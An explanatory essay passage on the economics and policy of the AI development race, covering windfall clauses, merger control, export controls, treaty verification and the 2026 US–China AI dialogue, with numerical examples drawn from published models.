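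A firm can also slow its rivals by convincingly committing to a slower pace. In the two-firm contest, if one firm binds itself to spend 7 per cent on speed instead of 14, the other does best to cut its share to 11 per cent, and the risk of disaster falls from 31 to 27 per cent. Both firms benefit, but the one that made the promise gains only 3 while its rival gains 17, so each would rather the other went first. The promise also has to be hard to withdraw. Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, which shows how easily a company can rewrite a voluntary one.

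The Chicago economists also see merit in a publicly funded project that puts safety before speed. It could reach AGI more safely itself and lead private firms to take more care. In the simple contest, if a public project the size of one firm joins the two private firms and spends 7 per cent on speed, the risk stays at about 31 per cent. The project is safer when it wins, but the private firms respond to the extra competitor by raising the share they spend on speed to 16 per cent. If the project replaces one of the firms instead, the risk falls to 27 per cent. This suggests that a government would do better to take over an existing developer, or to outbid one for its staff and chips, than to add another competitor.

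### Why merger control may pull the other way

If having fewer firms makes the race safer, a government might let developers merge. In the contest, mergers that reduce ten firms to five barely change the risk. The large reduction comes when the last two firms merge, which is the merger a competition authority has most reason to block.

Economists disagree about whether each additional firm adds to the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who all die if their activity passes an unknown threshold. The danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but further players make everyone *less* reckless. Polborn also co-authored the Chicago model, so the difference comes from the models' assumptions rather than from rival schools of economics. In these models, two competitors are more dangerous than one, but the models give a regulator much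 less guidance on whether to prefer three developers or six.

Competition has benefits that these models leave out. In the earlier market where firms choose how much to sell, the price falls from 50 dollars with one firm to 40 with two and 35 with three. Competitors also scrutinise each other, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. A researcher who thinks her employer is careless can join a rival, as Jan Leike did. If there were only one developer, her only alternative would be to leave the field. A single developer might also become too powerful for its government to punish, and a mistake in its methods would affect every system in use.

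A safety regulator and a competition authority could therefore each apply its own test correctly and reach opposite conclusions about the same merger. American law leaves little room for compromise between the two tests. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids mergers that may substantially lessen competition, and in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) the Supreme Court held that wider social or economic benefits could not save such a merger.

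British law is more flexible because the government can add to the public interests that ministers may weigh against competition. In 2008 it added the stability of the financial system, and allowed Lloyds TSB to take over HBOS, a rival bank close to collapse, despite the Office of Fair Trading's concerns about competition. It could add AI safety in the same way. However, a merger can concentrate a risk instead of removing it, and the merged bank then needed about 20 billion pounds of public money.

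A government could also separate the two markets by having one joint body train the most capable systems and license them on equal terms to many firms, which would compete to sell products. That would keep prices down but would not change the concentration of power.

### Sharing the prize

Under a windfall clause, developers promise to give away a large part of any extreme profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the idea in 2020, mainly to spread the benefits of AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines whether the clause would also make the race safer. It adds the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which teams take more risks when the enmity between them, e, is higher.

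The winner gives away a share τ of the prize. A second number, d, measures how the teams regard the donation, on the same scale as enmity. If d is 0, they value money given to good causes as much as money they keep. If d is 1, they value it no more than a disaster. The clause has the same effect on the teams' choices as reducing their enmity from e to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

In the earlier example with full enmity and a known lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster. If the teams pledge half the prize and d is 0.2, enmity falls from 1 to 0.56, and the leader can raise its safety from 0.3 to 0.54 without being overtaken. A pledge of 74 per cent makes the leader completely safe. Its expected payoff rises from 0.3 to 0.85 because it is certain to receive the prize, even though it gives most of it away.

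If d is 1, the clause has no effect, whatever share the teams pledge, because the donation doesn't change the difference between winning and losing relative to the value of success. In the example, the leader refuses any clause if d is above 0.77. A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe has nothing to gain by signing.

Teams may also sign before they know who is ahead. The table, calculated from the model's formulas, gives the highest d at which they would pledge the whole prize. As before, µ is the maximum capability.

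| Race | Risk of disaster without a clause | Highest d at which teams would pledge everything |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five teams, µ = 2, e = 0.5 | 45% | 0.67 |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 67% | 0.83 |

Teams accept a less attractive clause when the race is more dangerous, because they then have little to lose. With five teams, they would sign even if they disliked the prize going to the chosen causes (up to 0.67) more than a rival winning (0.5).

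These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the winner pays. Bova, Müller and Harack acknowledge that a developer with enormous profits might disrupt legal proceedings against it. A tax would remove the need for signatures, but a tax authority would face the same difficulty in collecting.

Sharing the prize would also make penalties more effective. If the winner of the two-company race must give up 90 of its 100 units, and both companies care equally little about the recipients, the fine needed at a 20 per cent detection rate falls from 257 to 32. But this works only if the winner can divide the prize, as a company can with profits. A government could hardly divide military superiority over a rival.

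### A rule that stops at the border

Suppose travel agencies A and B are in different countries, and only A's government punishes the use of maximisers. A switches to a satisficer and B does not. The harm to other travellers falls from 8 to 4, but A's profit falls from 3 to 1 and B's rises from 3 to 9. A would understandably ask its government to repeal the rule.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same trade-off for countries, which may hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow development if they think other countries won't adopt them. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing and called an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He expected any agreement to be unstable because governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that a few months'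 delay could leave them permanently behind.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who warned in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Abiri argues that the resulting policy fails even by the standard of national security. It works only if a lead lasts, regulation slows innovation and faster development makes the country safer, and he disputes all three.

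Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that permanently abandons its safety rules gains only a brief advantage. This is persuasive if rivals can always catch up. But RAND, an American research institute, describes the competing view that AGI could let a leader stay ahead permanently, in which case a few months might be decisive. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows, so a narrow gap is also a reason to expect more racing, even if racing achieves little.

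Abiri also argues that good rules often help innovation, because clear duties reduce uncertainty and attract investment. He credits environmental standards, for example, with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But a review he cites found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This weakens the case for deregulation, but it does not show that regulation makes companies more competitive.

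His argument about security is the most convincing. A country that removes its safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks and AI-designed biological weapons, and eventually to systems it cannot control, whatever its rival does. Rules against those dangers are worth having even if no other country copies them. The argument is weaker for rules that only slow development, because a foreign developer may still cause the same catastrophe slightly later.

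Whether a country should hold back may also depend on how its rival responds. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the assumption that racing is the dominant strategy, partly because when one country races, the other becomes more likely to. In the version of the booking-agency table where a lone maximiser earns 5, an agency can expect to earn more with a satisficer if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to use one too, and announcing a race would lower that probability.

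### Reaching developers abroad

A government can apply its rules to everyone who sells in its market. The EU's AI Act covers any developer that offers models in the EU, wherever the developer is based, so an American or Chinese company gains no advantage over a European one on sales there. If building one version of a system is cheaper than building two, a developer may follow the rules of the strictest large market everywhere.

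Excluding a developer from a market deters it only if it earns enough there. Suppose a foreign developer gains 3 billion dollars worldwide by using a maximiser. If losing a year of European sales would cost it 6.5 billion, a detection rate above 46 per cent is enough to deter it. If it earns only 1 billion a year in Europe, it will use the maximiser and accept exclusion even if it is certain to be caught. It could also sell a bounded system in Europe and use its maximiser at home. If a developer publishes its model for anyone to download, there may be no sales to block.

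By controlling computing hardware, a country can restrict AI developers who sell nothing there. A few companies design and make nearly all the most advanced chips, and the United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, though it has changed the limits several times. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, if such controls widen the leader's advantage from 0.1 to 0.3 under full enmity, its risk of disaster falls from 90 to 70 per cent, assuming it uses the advantage to improve safety. Controls also give the restricted country a reason to develop its own chips, and they make it less willing to discuss limits on AI.

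### What a treaty would have to verify

A treaty would need a limit that inspectors can measure, such as the computation used in training, and a record of who owns the chips. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. The 30,000 chips in the earlier training example would draw roughly 40 megawatts with their cooling. However, a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors would need access to the machines or to reliable records of their work. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from Perry World House, describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and proposes, as one alternative, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

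In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. They note that the firms could also stand for countries. Further development raises a firm's profits but risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk remains until both have stopped.

Suppose another year of development would raise one side's profits by 10 per cent if the other stood still, while the risk of disaster is 15 per cent a year. Each side then wants to stop, provided the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the gain from continuing alone falls below the risk. If detection is very slow, both may race for ever, which makes disaster certain. With fast enough detection they always stop, but they go past that point by a period of the same order as the delay. If that period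 equals the delay, a six-month delay adds about 7 percentage points of risk in this example, and a two-week delay adds about 0.6.

Faster detection can also do harm, because it gives each side more reason to wait for the other to stop first. Its effect depends on trust. If each side thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until disaster. At an intermediate level of trust, they may stop at once or never. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this middle range, faster detection can first eliminate the possibility of an early stop and then, when it is fast enough, restore it. A modest improvement in inspection could therefore fail to bring the steady progress a government expected.

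Inspectors may also make a race more dangerous by revealing how close the competitors are. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, states that learn they are close cut safety drastically, while those that learn they are far apart compete less. Inspectors who report only whether a state has kept to the limit would avoid some of this danger.

### The US–China talks of 2026

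Earlier talks had shown how far the two governments were from such a treaty. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and changed the subject to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries nevertheless agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

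The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May and agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

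After a second summit in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. In their official statements, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither statement mentions inspections, a penalty or a limit on development.

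On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik quoted Bessent as saying that the work had begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). He also said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Common tests would help with a later treaty, because both sides would need to agree on what counts as a dangerous system.

Before the incident channel can work, each government must require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two governments must agree on which incidents to share, says Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The new laws in Illinois and New York require such reports, but to state officials. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be about as much as relations between the two countries allow.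 He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.
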